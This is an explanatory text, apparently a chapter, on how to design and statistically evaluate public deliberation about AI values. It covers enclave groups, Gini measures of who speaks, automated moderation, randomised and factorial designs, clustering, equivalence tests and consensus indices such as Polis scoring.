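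Bergman and colleagues also compared their rules with those that developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Between 30% and 73% of the developers' rules concerned avoiding harm, compared with 11% of STELA's. Rules about impartiality made up 21% of STELA's and at most 4% of any developer's. The researchers suggest that people whose experience others often dismiss may care especially about a chatbot that treats them fairly. That may be right, but the researchers had removed the most offensive answers beforehand, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against them. The researchers also didn't run mixed sessions with the same conversations, so we can't tell how separating the groups affected the rules. The wish for sources, for example, may be common among all sorts of people.

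The sessions didn't require participants to reach a joint decision, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process wasn't fully deliberative. Among later projects, Raman's CALMA also starts from what one community says, while Sharma and colleagues added a vote under randomly assigned rules.

### Measuring who speaks in a mixed group

Much of the argument for enclaves depends on the claim that disadvantaged people get less of a say in mixed groups. Researchers can check part of this claim by counting words. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015) did so in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, using transcripts from the 2012 Community Forum, an American trial in which 961 people discussed the use of medical evidence in various online and face-to-face formats. For each session, they calculated each participant's share of contributions, share of words and average contribution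 length.

To measure inequality within a session they used the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. It runs from 0, when everyone says the same amount, to 1, when one person does all the talking:

G = (N + 1)/(N − 1) − 2 Σ PX / (N(N − 1)m)

N is the number of people, X is the number of words a person spoke, m is the average of X, and P is the person's rank, with 1 for whoever spoke most. In an invented session, five people speak 1,000 words between them:

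| Person | Words (X) | Rank (P) | P × X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Ben | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Chidi | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Dev | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Esi | 50 | 5 | 250 |

The last column adds up to 2,150 and the average is 200 words. The index is therefore 6/4 − (2 × 2,150)/(5 × 4 × 200) = 1.5 − 1.075 = 0.425.

The Gini index doesn't show who the quiet people are. If Dev and Esi are the two blind members of the group, blind people make up 40% of it and speak 15% of the words. If Ana and Dev are the blind members, they speak half of the words, but the index is still 0.425. So researchers also need to measure the share of words each population speaks. Neither number measures influence. The man who told the broadband panel about his stolen identity changed its recommendations, and he could have done so without speaking for long.

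In the 2012 trial, the index for words averaged 0.44 in the online voice groups, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 in two of the face-to-face formats and 0.45 in the third. Online voice was significantly less equal than the first two, and the third had groups of about 24 people, against nine or ten online, so Showers and colleagues are generous in describing online voice as on a par with meeting in person. An optional text forum scored 0.70, mainly because many people never posted. Among those who did, the index was 0.47 on the forum and 0.35 when the same people met in person.

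Women spoke about as much as men in the online voice groups, but significantly less in one of the face-to-face formats. Race made more of a difference online, where white participants tended to speak more words and black participants fewer, with correlations of 0.19 and −0.13. These effects are small, but a racial gap remained online after Showers and colleagues allowed for age and education, and none remained face to face. They call the finding provisional and suspect that lighter facilitation online was responsible. Everyone in their data spoke English and had internet access, so the figures leave out many of the people organisers find hardest to include.

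Participants' ratings of fairness are a poor substitute for counting how much each group spoke. In all but one of the formats that participants rated, black participants considered the discussion more equal than white participants did, even where black participants had spoken less.

### Automated moderation on Stanford's platform

The online groups in 2012 had student facilitators. Software does most of the facilitation on the platform that Stanford has developed since 2018 and used for its forums with Meta. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe how the software allots time in groups of ideally 8 to 15 people.

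The software mutes everyone by default. A participant who clicks a button to speak gets 45 seconds if nobody else is talking, and otherwise joins a queue that the whole group can see. After her turn, she can rejoin at the back. She can also interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock, but must then wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone receives a prompt. Anyone who hasn't spoken for a set time, typically three minutes, receives a private prompt. Some prompts include the agenda argument that the group has discussed least.

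These rules limit how long a turn lasts but not how many turns a person takes. If only four members of a group of ten join the queue and they share the time equally, the other six get none. The Gini index is then 0.67, even though no turn exceeds 45 seconds. The designers considered a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable, but preferred one that participants could follow.

The result therefore depends on whether the prompts persuade quiet people to speak. The prompts draw attention to the button visually, so a blind participant would miss them unless her screen reader announced them. Their arguments also come from a list that the organisers approved in advance. Such a prompt might remind a group to discuss cost, but it wouldn't have raised identity theft in the Silicon Valley discussion, because the organisers hadn't thought of it.

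Gelauff and colleagues cite two randomised comparisons of the platform with other ways of deliberating. In Finland, researchers assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or over ordinary video chat, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only version in Nepal gave mostly similar results. An earlier comparison found that participants were about as satisfied as those at in-person events. This is decent evidence that the platform can replace a human moderator without changing the outcome much, but it isn't evidence that the software evens out how much people speak. Opinions can shift by the same amount in a group where three people do most of the talking, and satisfaction was misleading in 2012.

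The platform does collect the data for a better test. It records the length of every turn and skips some prompts at random, so researchers can compare how much people speak after a prompt with how much they speak when one is skipped. They could then check whether the prompts work as well for women, older people or those with a poor connection as they do for other participants.

### Separate first, then together

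Organisers can have groups deliberate separately at one stage and together at another. Abdullah and colleagues recommend enclaves as one stage of a larger discussion, and describe a deliberative poll on reconciliation between Australia and its Indigenous peoples that worked this way. Indigenous participants first met in several regions, and their discussions informed the proposals that a nationally representative meeting later considered. A national sample alone might have included too few Indigenous participants to put several in each small group.

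Facing Racism in a Diverse Nation, a series of dialogues in the United States, alternated between separate and mixed groups in some communities. These communities began with two sessions for people of the same racial or ethnic background, one about their own experience and one to prepare for the mixed discussion. Six mixed sessions followed, and then the separate groups met once more to decide whether to take any action of their own. Abdullah and colleagues present this as an example of good design but give no evidence that it worked.

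In the dispute over Be My AI, the first stage would let blind users work out what they need from a description and where they disagree. In the second stage, they would have to answer people who don't want an app to describe them, and those people would have to explain why a blind person should know less about a photograph than a sighted person. Organisers would need to recruit extra blind participants for the mixed stage too, or each would be a token participant again. Organisers would be asking for more time from blind people than from everyone else, and should pay them for it.

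For AI values, STELA provides only the first stage, separate sessions. Its four groups never met, and the researchers combined their rules. To test the full design, organisers could randomly assign some participants to separate sessions followed by mixed ones, and others to mixed sessions throughout. They could compare how much disadvantaged members spoke in the mixed sessions and how many of their concerns reached the final recommendations. Both versions would need the same total hours, because otherwise any improvement might come from extra practice.

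## What a randomised comparison of deliberation can show

Suppose blind people who deliberate separately end up keener on an app that describes strangers' faces than blind people in mixed groups. If they chose their own groups, the separate sessions may have attracted people who were already keener on the app. Random assignment removes this explanation because the two sets of people then differ at the start only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then calculate how large a difference chance alone would usually produce.

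Random assignment doesn't make a sample representative, though. A voting rule that suits Inclusive.AI's young graduates might confuse someone who left school at 12.

Random assignment also stops making the groups comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each one. In a paper on empathy in their Finnish immigration experiment, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä report that among people assigned to like-minded anti-immigration groups, those with little empathy for immigrants were less willing to take part. The people who turned up may have been easier to persuade than those who stayed away, which could explain some of the tolerance these groups developed. Researchers can reduce the problem by surveying the absentees too and comparing everyone according to their original assignment. This measures the effect of being invited, which is usually smaller than the effect of taking part.

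### The control group depends on the question

"Does deliberation work?" can mean several things, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | What the control group does | What both groups should share |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole process change opinions? | Only answers the surveys | Survey questions and dates |
| Does discussion add anything to information? | Reads the same material alone | Material and, ideally, time |
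| Is one format better than another? | Deliberates in the other format | Topic, material and hours |
| Does the voting rule matter? | Votes under the other rule | Everything before the vote |

Deliberative polls usually test whether the whole process changes opinions. In a Brazilian poll on antimicrobial resistance in 2024, 188 people deliberated and another 178 only answered the same questions, according to The Trinity Challenge's *AMR Brazil Country Report* (2026). The control group shows how much opinions would have moved anyway, perhaps because of the news or because people had thought about the first survey. In an American deliberative poll in 2019, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. PolicyEd, a website that explains policy research, reports that the control group's positions hardly changed over the same three days. So the event almost certainly caused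 much of the fall, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the briefing material.

A randomised comparison can isolate the effect of discussion only if the control group receives the same information. Even then, people who discuss a subject for five hours have spent more time on it than people who read about it for one. Some researchers therefore give the control group a different activity. In one experiment in *Beyond argumentation*, a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, some participants had a Socratic dialogue with an AI about a political issue, while others had an AI correct their grammar. Both groups used AI, so the novelty of using it can't explain the difference between them.

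Comparisons of deliberation formats can also mislead. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) describes a three-week text discussion of population policy among 510 Singaporeans. The researchers varied how heavily moderators intervened and whether a group mostly supported government policy, mostly opposed it or was mixed. People under light moderation considered the policy more legitimate and one another's claims more valid than people under heavy moderation. This finding about moderation is usable, but the finding about group composition is much weaker. Participants in groups that mostly opposed the policy rated it less legitimate, but researchers can't randomly assign someone to oppose a policy, and opponents would probably have rated it lower in any group.

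Researchers comparing voting rules can randomly assign the rule before or after discussion. Both designs are legitimate, but they measure different effects. If people learn the rule only after their discussion, any difference comes from the vote itself. If they learn it beforehand, the rule may also change how they talk, as in the experiments where women in the minority had least influence under majority rule.

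### The Community Forum trial

The 2012 Community Forum, the American trial whose transcripts Showers and colleagues used for their word counts, is a good model for comparing formats. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality paid for it. Participants discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. As in the example of the nurse and the CEO, facts are relevant to this question but can't settle it.

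*Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) describes four deliberation formats and a control group that only read. Everyone received the same basic reading material. Showers and colleagues report the number of people in each format.

| Arm | People | Time | Setting | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | 309 | 2 hours | In person, groups of 12 | None |
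| Community Deliberation | 292 | 6 hours over two weeks | In person and on a text forum, groups of 12 | Two, on the forum |
| Online Deliberative Polling | 262 | 5 hours over four weeks | Online by voice, groups of 12 | Three, with recorded answers |
| Citizens' Panel | 98 | 20 hours over 2.5 days | In person, groups of 24 to 30 | Seven, in person |
| Reading only | 377 | About 1 hour | Alone at home | None |

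The American Institutes for Research (AIR), which ran the trial, reports that deliberators' average score on a seven-question knowledge test rose from 38% to 51%. Without a control group, deliberation would have seemed to add 13 percentage points. But the scores of people who only read rose from 40% to 48%, so deliberation added about five points to what people gained from reading and from seeing the questions twice. This is roughly a third of a question per person.

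Deliberation also shifted attitudes to the use of evidence. Compared with reading alone, each of the four formats produced a statistically significant change on at least one measure of knowledge or attitudes. This is a low bar, because each extra measure adds another chance of a false positive. Carman and colleagues had not predicted which way attitudes would move, so a shift in either direction could count.

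The trial gives weaker evidence about why one format might work better than another. The Citizens' Panel lasted ten times as long as the Brief Citizens' Deliberation, had groups twice as large, covered five case studies instead of one and let participants question experts. If panel members learned more, any of these differences could be the reason.

Recruitment complicated the comparison further. Few people would have agreed in advance to accept any of the four formats, including the one that took 20 hours, so Carman and colleagues required participants to be willing to join at least two. They first assigned people at random to deliberation or reading, then assigned each deliberator at random to one of the formats they had accepted. As a result, deliberators as a whole resembled the control group, but the Citizens' Panel included only people who could spare two and a half days. Direct comparisons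 between the formats had to adjust for this. The formats also filled up sooner than expected, so the researchers placed a small number of late recruits, many of them not from minority groups, straight into the control group. They acknowledge that this compromised the randomisation to a limited extent.

The trial required every participant to have internet access, even in the face-to-face formats. Otherwise the comparison would have been unfair, because only the face-to-face groups could have included people without access.

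### Factorial designs and how many people they need

A factorial design varies two or more features and tests every combination, so it can separate the effects of features that the Community Forum's formats combined. For example, a four-arm experiment on the image generator might seat people in separate or mixed groups and also vary whether each person casts one vote or spreads several tokens across the options. The invented averages below show how fair participants considered the process, on a scale from 1 to 7.

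| | One vote each | Tokens to spread | Effect of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 4.8 | 5.0 | +0.2 |
| Mixed groups | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |

The main effect of tokens is the average of the two effects in the last column, or 0.5. The interaction is the difference between them, 0.6. The interaction is more interesting here because it suggests that tokens mainly help where a majority could otherwise outvote everyone else. Separate experiments on seating and voting would not have revealed this interaction.

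Factorial designs are efficient for main effects because every participant counts towards both. With 44 people in each arm, or 176 in all, 88 people with tokens are compared with 88 without. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the true effect is of a certain size, the experiment has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the usual 5% threshold, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors. In units of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, that gives:

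Main effect: 2.8 × √(1/88 + 1/88) ≈ 0.42

Interaction: 2.8 × √(1/44 + 1/44 + 1/44 + 1/44) ≈ 0.84

The interaction needs to be twice as large as the main effect to be detected with the same power, because it is a difference between two differences, each measured on only half of the sample. If fairness ratings had a standard deviation of one point, this experiment would have about a 90% chance of detecting the main effect of 0.5 but only about an even chance of detecting the interaction of 0.6. Detecting an interaction of 0.42 with 80% power would take four times as many people, 704 in all.

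Those thresholds are high for research of this kind. An experiment with 176 people would probably have missed the small penalty for AI facilitation that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found. When a small trial shows no significant difference, it is often because the trial had too few participants to detect one.

### Why people who talk together count as a cluster

The calculation above assumes that each person's answer is independent of everyone else's, which isn't true in a discussion. After one man on the Silicon Valley broadband panel described having his identity stolen, the whole group became concerned about privacy. Researchers who treated the 12 members as separate evidence that deliberation makes people care about privacy would be counting one man's story 12 times.

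Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. For groups of m people and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the loss of precision is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

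With groups of 10 and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the 176 participants provide about as much information as 121 independent people. The smallest detectable main effect rises from 0.42 to about 0.51 standard deviations, and the smallest detectable interaction rises from 0.84 to about 1.02. These figures are a little optimistic, since each arm would have only four or five groups, and one domineering participant could distort a quarter of an arm's responses. Researchers who ignore the grouping will report margins of error that are too narrow and will be more likely to find effects that aren't there.

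Adding groups helps far more than enlarging them. If the correlation between members of the same group is 0.05, four groups can never provide more information than 80 independent people, however many people sit in each. The 98 members of the Community Forum's Citizens' Panel appear to have met in just four groups, judging by the number of transcripts that Showers and colleagues list. At that correlation, they provided about as much information as 45 independent people. The correlation may well have been higher after members had spent 20 hours together.

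Carman and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between all deliberators and the control group, but for any single format the difference had to be at least 0.5. They argued that a smaller difference wouldn't matter to a sponsor choosing between formats with such different costs. This is a reasonable way to set the size of a trial, as long as nobody later takes a non-significant difference to mean that a two-hour session is just as good.

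### Showing people one another's experiences

A recent experiment had four arms of almost exactly 44 people each, as in the example. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. They recruited 181 American workers through Prolific and varied two features. Some participants had a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and views on work. Some saw a visualisation that placed each interviewee on a map according to how strongly a language model predicted that person would support a proposal. They could click on a figure to hear excerpts from that person's interview.

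| | No visualisation | Visualisation |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 47 people | 44 people |
| Interview | 48 people | 42 people |

Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then saw a simulated result that always went against them. For those who saw the map, Fulay and colleagues selected the profiles so that average support matched the announced outcome. People judge a process more kindly when they win. One participant said in a follow-up interview that a favourable result would mean that someone had listened, and an unfavourable one would mean the opposite. Because everyone lost, this tendency could not affect the comparison.

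The visualisation raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77 (0.47 to 1.07). Both effects are well above the 0.42 threshold. However, they apply only to people who had not done an interview. This follows from the equation that Fulay and colleagues used, shown here without the adjustments for age, politics and so on:

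Y = β₀ + β₁ × Interview + β₂ × Visualisation + β₃ × Interview × Visualisation

Interview and Visualisation are each 1 for people who had that feature and 0 for the rest. Without an interview, the last term is zero and the effect of the visualisation is β₂, which is 0.71 for trust. With an interview, the effect is β₂ + β₃. The interaction β₃ was −0.53, so the visualisation raised trust by only about 0.18 among interviewees, which could easily be due to chance. The average effect over both groups is about 0.45.

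Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so were more resentful when they lost. They may be right, but the interaction is much less certain than the main result. Its 90% interval runs from −0.95 to −0.11, and the experiment was too small to detect an interaction of that size reliably. Interviewees also had to come back for a second session about a week later, whereas the researchers recruited new people for the arms without an interview. Those who returned may have been more patient, or keener on politics, than the newcomers. This weakens any comparison between interviewees and the others, including the interaction, but not the comparison of people with and without the visualisation within each group.

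It is also unclear which part of the visualisation mattered. People without it voted and then learned that they had lost, without seeing anyone else's opinion. One participant called the process "so impersonal". Fulay and colleagues concede that this arm may have been artificially weak as a test of social connection. A plain bar chart of the votes might have produced much of the gain in trust, and some participants said they valued seeing how people voted. A third version with the chart but no personal stories would have tested this.

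Participants explored the map alone, so discussion could not make their answers alike, and the researchers had no groups to treat as clusters. People who saw the map listened to an average of six minutes of audio, and nobody had to answer an objection. The experiment is therefore evidence about hearing other people's experiences, which is one part of deliberation, but not about exchanging reasons.

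### When an effect differs by region

A process may work in one country and fail in another. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Each participant had 10 to 15 exchanges with Llama, Meta's openly available language model, on a subject such as abortion or genetically modified food. In two of the three arms, the chatbot presented arguments that people in a particular country make on both sides of the subject, from either the participant's own culture or the other one. In the control arm, it persistently defended one side. Participants wrote in English, Spanish or Portuguese, rated the replies with emojis, and answered questions about intercultural empathy before and after the conversation.

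The researchers, who revised the paper in July 2026, conclude that the deliberative chatbot increased empathy among Americans but not among Latin Americans. The evidence for this in the April 2025 version is indirect. Americans who talked to the chatbot about the other culture reacted more positively, and people who reacted more positively showed more empathy afterwards. The estimated effect through these reactions was 0.038 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.073) for Americans and 0.013 (−0.010 to 0.036) for Latin Americans.

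The effect along this path could be the same in both regions, even though only one of those intervals excludes zero. The difference between the two estimates is 0.025, and the standard errors in the paper give it a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.07. Detecting a difference in effects, which is an interaction, requires a large sample. With 605 people divided roughly equally among six cells, a comparison of two arms across two regions has 80% power only if the effects differ by at least about 0.56 standard deviations.

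The study randomised which chatbot people got but not whether they enjoyed it, and people who enjoy a conversation about another culture may have been more open to begin with. Because the control chatbot was stubborn, it is also hard to know whether the balanced one did good or the stubborn one annoyed people. A third group that had a neutral conversation about something else would have been a useful comparison.

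Villanueva and colleagues blame gaps in the model's cultural knowledge. A Brazilian participant complained that a reply showed a lack of knowledge and read like an essay for the national school exam. This explanation is plausible and, if correct, important for any plan to use AI in deliberation across the Global South. But Latin Americans also tagged the chatbot as disrespectful more often whichever version they used, which suggests a general problem with its Spanish and Portuguese or a different way of using the tags. The researchers couldn't assign nationality at random, so anything that goes with it, including language, could be the cause. They could test the effect of language by randomly assigning bilingual participants a language for the chat.

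A regional difference in effects is also easy to confuse with a regional difference in values. The following invented figures show support for letting an image generator use personal data, among people assigned at random to deliberate or not in four countries:

| Country | Without deliberation | With deliberation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| B | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
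| C | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| D | 50% | 50% | None |

Countries A and B have different values, but deliberation has the same effect in both, so a developer might reasonably offer different settings in each. Countries C and D have the same values until people deliberate. If an organiser surveyed only the deliberators, C and D would appear to disagree by 15 points, and a developer might adapt the product to an apparent cultural difference that was caused by a bad translation in D. The organiser should instead fix the translation and run the deliberation again.

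The effects of deliberation don't always differ between groups. AIR reports that in the Community Forum, knowledge rose by similar amounts regardless of people's race, ethnicity or education. This may be because everyone in that trial spoke English comfortably and took part in a process designed in their own country.

### Choosing what to measure

The experiments so far measured knowledge, trust, empathy and opinions, and a process can improve one of these without improving the others. Fulay and colleagues measured 17 outcomes and estimated three effects on each: those of the interview, the visualisation and the two combined. With about 50 estimates, two or three would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if nothing had worked. Their main results on trust and understanding are too strong to be easily explained this way, but some of the weaker ones may be due to chance. Preregistration, which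 Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used in their experiment, avoids much of this problem.

Opinion change is the traditional measure, but it can't alone show whether people had good reasons for changing their minds. Researchers also need to measure it directly instead of asking people whether their views changed. Participants who saw the visualisation were somewhat more likely to say their views had shifted (0.32 standard deviations, p = 0.08), but their actual support for the policies hardly changed.

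Knowledge questions have right answers, so their results are easier to interpret. They are especially useful for checking whether a briefing worked in every language. However, Carman and colleagues call a gain in knowledge necessary but insufficient for effective deliberation. Someone can learn exactly how an image generator uses personal data and still have no better idea whether it should use that data.

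Perceived fairness matters because people who think a process is unfair may reject its result or refuse to come back. But it can be badly misleading. In Fulay and colleagues' own experiment, the visualisation made people trust a procedure whose outcome the researchers had fixed in advance. Some participants suspected that the percentages weren't real, and one felt reassured on hearing their own recorded voice. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had chosen the mix of profiles to make that participant lose. A company could show its users a similar display, get excellent fairness ratings and still ignore what they wanted.

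The quality of people's reasons is closest to what deliberation is for, and the hardest to measure. People can change their opinions without giving better reasons. In *Beyond argumentation*, people with extreme views became more moderate after the Socratic dialogue, but an analysis of the transcripts found that they considered other perspectives more without arguing any better. Whether that counts as success depends on whether deliberation is meant to improve people's arguments or make them more open to other views.

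Transcripts also can't be used to assess people who only read, because they don't produce any. Researchers could instead ask participants in every arm to write the best argument against their own view, before and after. Judges who don't know which arm a person was in could then score the answers. In the dispute over Be My AI, a blind participant would have to argue the case of the stranger in the photograph, and a sighted one would have to explain what a blind person loses when the app leaves out a face.

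## How agreement and difference between groups are measured

If blind and sighted people have both deliberated about Be My AI, a claim that they "converged" could mean that they agreed before deliberating, that they started with different views and moved closer, or that researchers found the same theme in both sets of transcripts.

| Claim | Measure | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| The groups agreed from the start | Equivalence test on the first survey | A margin chosen in advance and enough people |
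| The groups moved closer | Change in the gap between their averages | Surveys before and after, plus a control group |
| The groups raised the same theme | Number of discussions with the theme, and agreement between coders | Transcripts and at least two coders |

Confusing these claims can lead to bad decisions. If the groups agreed from the start, a survey would have found that for less money than deliberation. If they only raised the same theme, they may want opposite things done about it.

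### Why "no significant difference" isn't agreement

Researchers sometimes report that two groups agree because they found no statistically significant difference between the groups' averages, but the study may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, and then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% threshold, the groups count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

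For example, two groups might rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they support letting an app describe strangers' faces, with a margin of 0.5 points. In both of these invented studies, the averages differ by 0.3:

| | Standard error 0.35 | Standard error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the gap | −0.39 to 0.99 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Significantly different? | No | Yes |
| 90% interval for the gap | −0.28 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
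| Equivalent within 0.5? | No | Yes |

With the larger standard error, the true gap could be zero or nearly a full point, so the researchers can't claim that the groups differ or that they agree. They can claim both with the smaller standard error, because it shows that the groups differ by too little to matter.

That precision requires large groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a standard error of 0.35 requires about 100 people per group, and 0.10 requires 1,250. On such a scale, groups the size of Inclusive.AI's (102 and 75 people) would give a standard error of about 0.38 and a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.63 points. Even if the two averages were identical, the test couldn't establish agreement to within half a point.

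Researchers need to set the margin within which two groups count as agreeing before they see the results, since almost any two groups would count as agreeing if the margin were wide enough. They should also compare how answers are distributed within each group as well as the averages, because a group in which everyone answers 5 has the same average as one split evenly between 0 and 10.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied an American deliberation on political and climate reform. They found that support voiced in a discussion predicted a larger shift in opinion when speakers justified it with examples. Among people who hadn't spoken on the topic, the estimated boost was 0.91. The estimate for new ideas was −0.07, but its standard error was 0.93, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to 1.8. The result for new ideas is inconclusive, because they could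 have mattered as much as examples, or more.

### Views that move closer

Researchers measure whether deliberation brought two groups closer together by comparing the gap between their averages before and after, then subtracting any change in the same gap in a control group. Suppose blind users average 8 and sighted people 5 before deliberation, and 7.5 and 6.5 afterwards. The gap has shrunk by 2 points, from 3 to 1. If it shrank from 3 to 2.6 in a control group that only answered the surveys, deliberation accounts for about 1.6 of those 2 points.

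Researchers should also report which group moved further. In this example, it was the sighted people. The gap would have shrunk just as much if the sighted people had stayed at 5 and the blind users had dropped to 6, but then the minority would have given way to the majority.

A control group is necessary because people's answers often move closer together when researchers simply ask them again. Goyal and colleagues measured this in two of the forums that Stanford ran with Meta, one in 32 countries in 2022 and the four-country forum on chatbots in 2023. They used the variance of the answers to each question, which measures how spread out the answers are.

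| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |

At the 2022 forum, disagreement typically fell more in the control group, which hadn't deliberated, than among people who had. Deliberation increased disagreement on some questions and reduced it on others. Without the control group, an organiser could have wrongly announced that deliberation reduced disagreement.

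The last row shows how far people kept their places relative to one another. To calculate this measure, Kendall's τ, researchers take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who gave the higher answer before still gave the higher answer afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

If everyone moves up two points, τ stays at 1. It falls when supporters become sceptics and vice versa, which the average and variance cannot show. In the 2022 control group, τ was 0.296, so about 35% of pairs switched order just from people answering twice, partly because the calculation orders tied answers at random. Among deliberators, about 38% of pairs switched. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect genuine reconsideration. That is plausible, although more erratic answers would also lower τ.

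These figures pool everyone in a forum, so they describe disagreement among individuals. Variance can fall within every country while the countries' averages move further apart. The figures also leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, including people who formed their first opinion during the event.

### vTaiwan's consensus index

vTaiwan, a public consultation process that began in Taiwan in 2014, used a single number for agreement in a workshop on AI regulation. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, describe the event, which they helped design. First, 104 people voted online on statements about AI. The organisers picked five that divided opinion and put them to a workshop in Taipei on 20 December 2024. The 44 people who attended had invited themselves. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree),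 discussed it and rated it again.

The consensus index rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on whether developers must be accountable for harm caused by AI content. It rose from 0.41 to 0.43 on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Yang and Bachmann define the index in two incompatible ways. In the main text it is the share of answers that match the majority opinion, but in a figure caption it is 1/(1 + SD), where SD is the standard deviation of the answers. The paper's "polarisation index", which also has two definitions, suggests that the caption is right. In the text it is the standard deviation divided by the range of the scale, which can hardly exceed 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2. The reported values include 0.75 and 0.95, which are possible only under the caption's definition, the standard deviation after the discussion divided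 by the standard deviation before it.

If the caption is also right about the consensus index, the rise from 0.44 to 0.47 means that the standard deviation fell from about 1.27 to 1.13, not that 47% of people agreed. With so few participants, that fall could easily be due to chance. Some people may also not have voted both times. Yang and Bachmann report that 53.1% of voters changed their answer on whether companies should disclose their algorithms and data, which matches 17 out of 32 people but no whole number out of 44.

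Average support for government action on stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69, moving the group from slightly against to moderately in favour. The index changed much less because it measures how close together the answers are, wherever they lie on the scale.

The evidence is too weak to support Yang and Bachmann's conclusion that deliberation reduced polarisation and built consensus. They don't describe a control group, and the Stanford figures show that answers can converge without any discussion. They also acknowledge that displaying the votes in real time may have drawn people towards the prevailing opinion.

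### The same theme in two transcripts

Researchers look for themes by coding, which means labelling each passage of a transcript with the topics or positions it contains. This is how STELA found the common ground among its four groups and how Inclusive.AI found its themes. Coding can pick up concerns that no survey covered, but its results depend on the coders' judgement.

Two or more coders should therefore label the same passages independently. Their raw rate of agreement is misleading, because coders who guess will sometimes agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

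α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, values of 0.8 or higher are reliable, and values below about 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions.

Even simple coding can produce low agreement. Goyal and colleagues asked four graduate students to judge whether each of 40 statements supported, opposed or was neutral towards a proposal. Alpha was 0.558, and all four students agreed on only 15 statements. The researchers used a language model to label all 6,232 statements, after finding that it generally matched the human consensus at least as well as an individual student did. They then averaged the labels within each discussion, which lets some errors cancel out. Errors don't cancel out this way when researchers report a theme based on a few quotations.

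It also helps to count themes, but researchers should count how many discussions raise a theme rather than how often people mention it, because members of a group pick up themes from one another. Researchers should also code what people wanted done about each theme. For example, blind users of an app that describes photographs and sighted strangers might both raise privacy, but the blind users might want the company not to store their photographs, while the strangers might not want the app to describe them at all. A coder who labels both passages "privacy" would record the shared topic but might miss a disagreement.

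### Group-aware consensus

Polis (also written Pol.is), the platform that most of OpenAI's grant projects resembled, calculates agreement directly from votes. Participants agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. The software places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. It then gives each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

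Score = Π (agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

The fraction estimates how likely a member of one group is to agree with the statement, and Π means the software multiplies the fractions for all groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted. They also stop the software from dividing by zero.

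The score can reverse the result of a majority vote. Here are two invented statements, on which everyone in groups of 90 and 10 has voted:

| | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 85 | 2 | 87% | 86/92 × 3/12 = 0.23 |
| Statement 2 | 63 | 7 | 70% | 64/92 × 8/12 = 0.46 |

Statement 1 has more supporters than Statement 2, but its score is half as high because most of the small group oppose it. The Computational Democracy Project intends this scoring method to protect against the tyranny of the majority.

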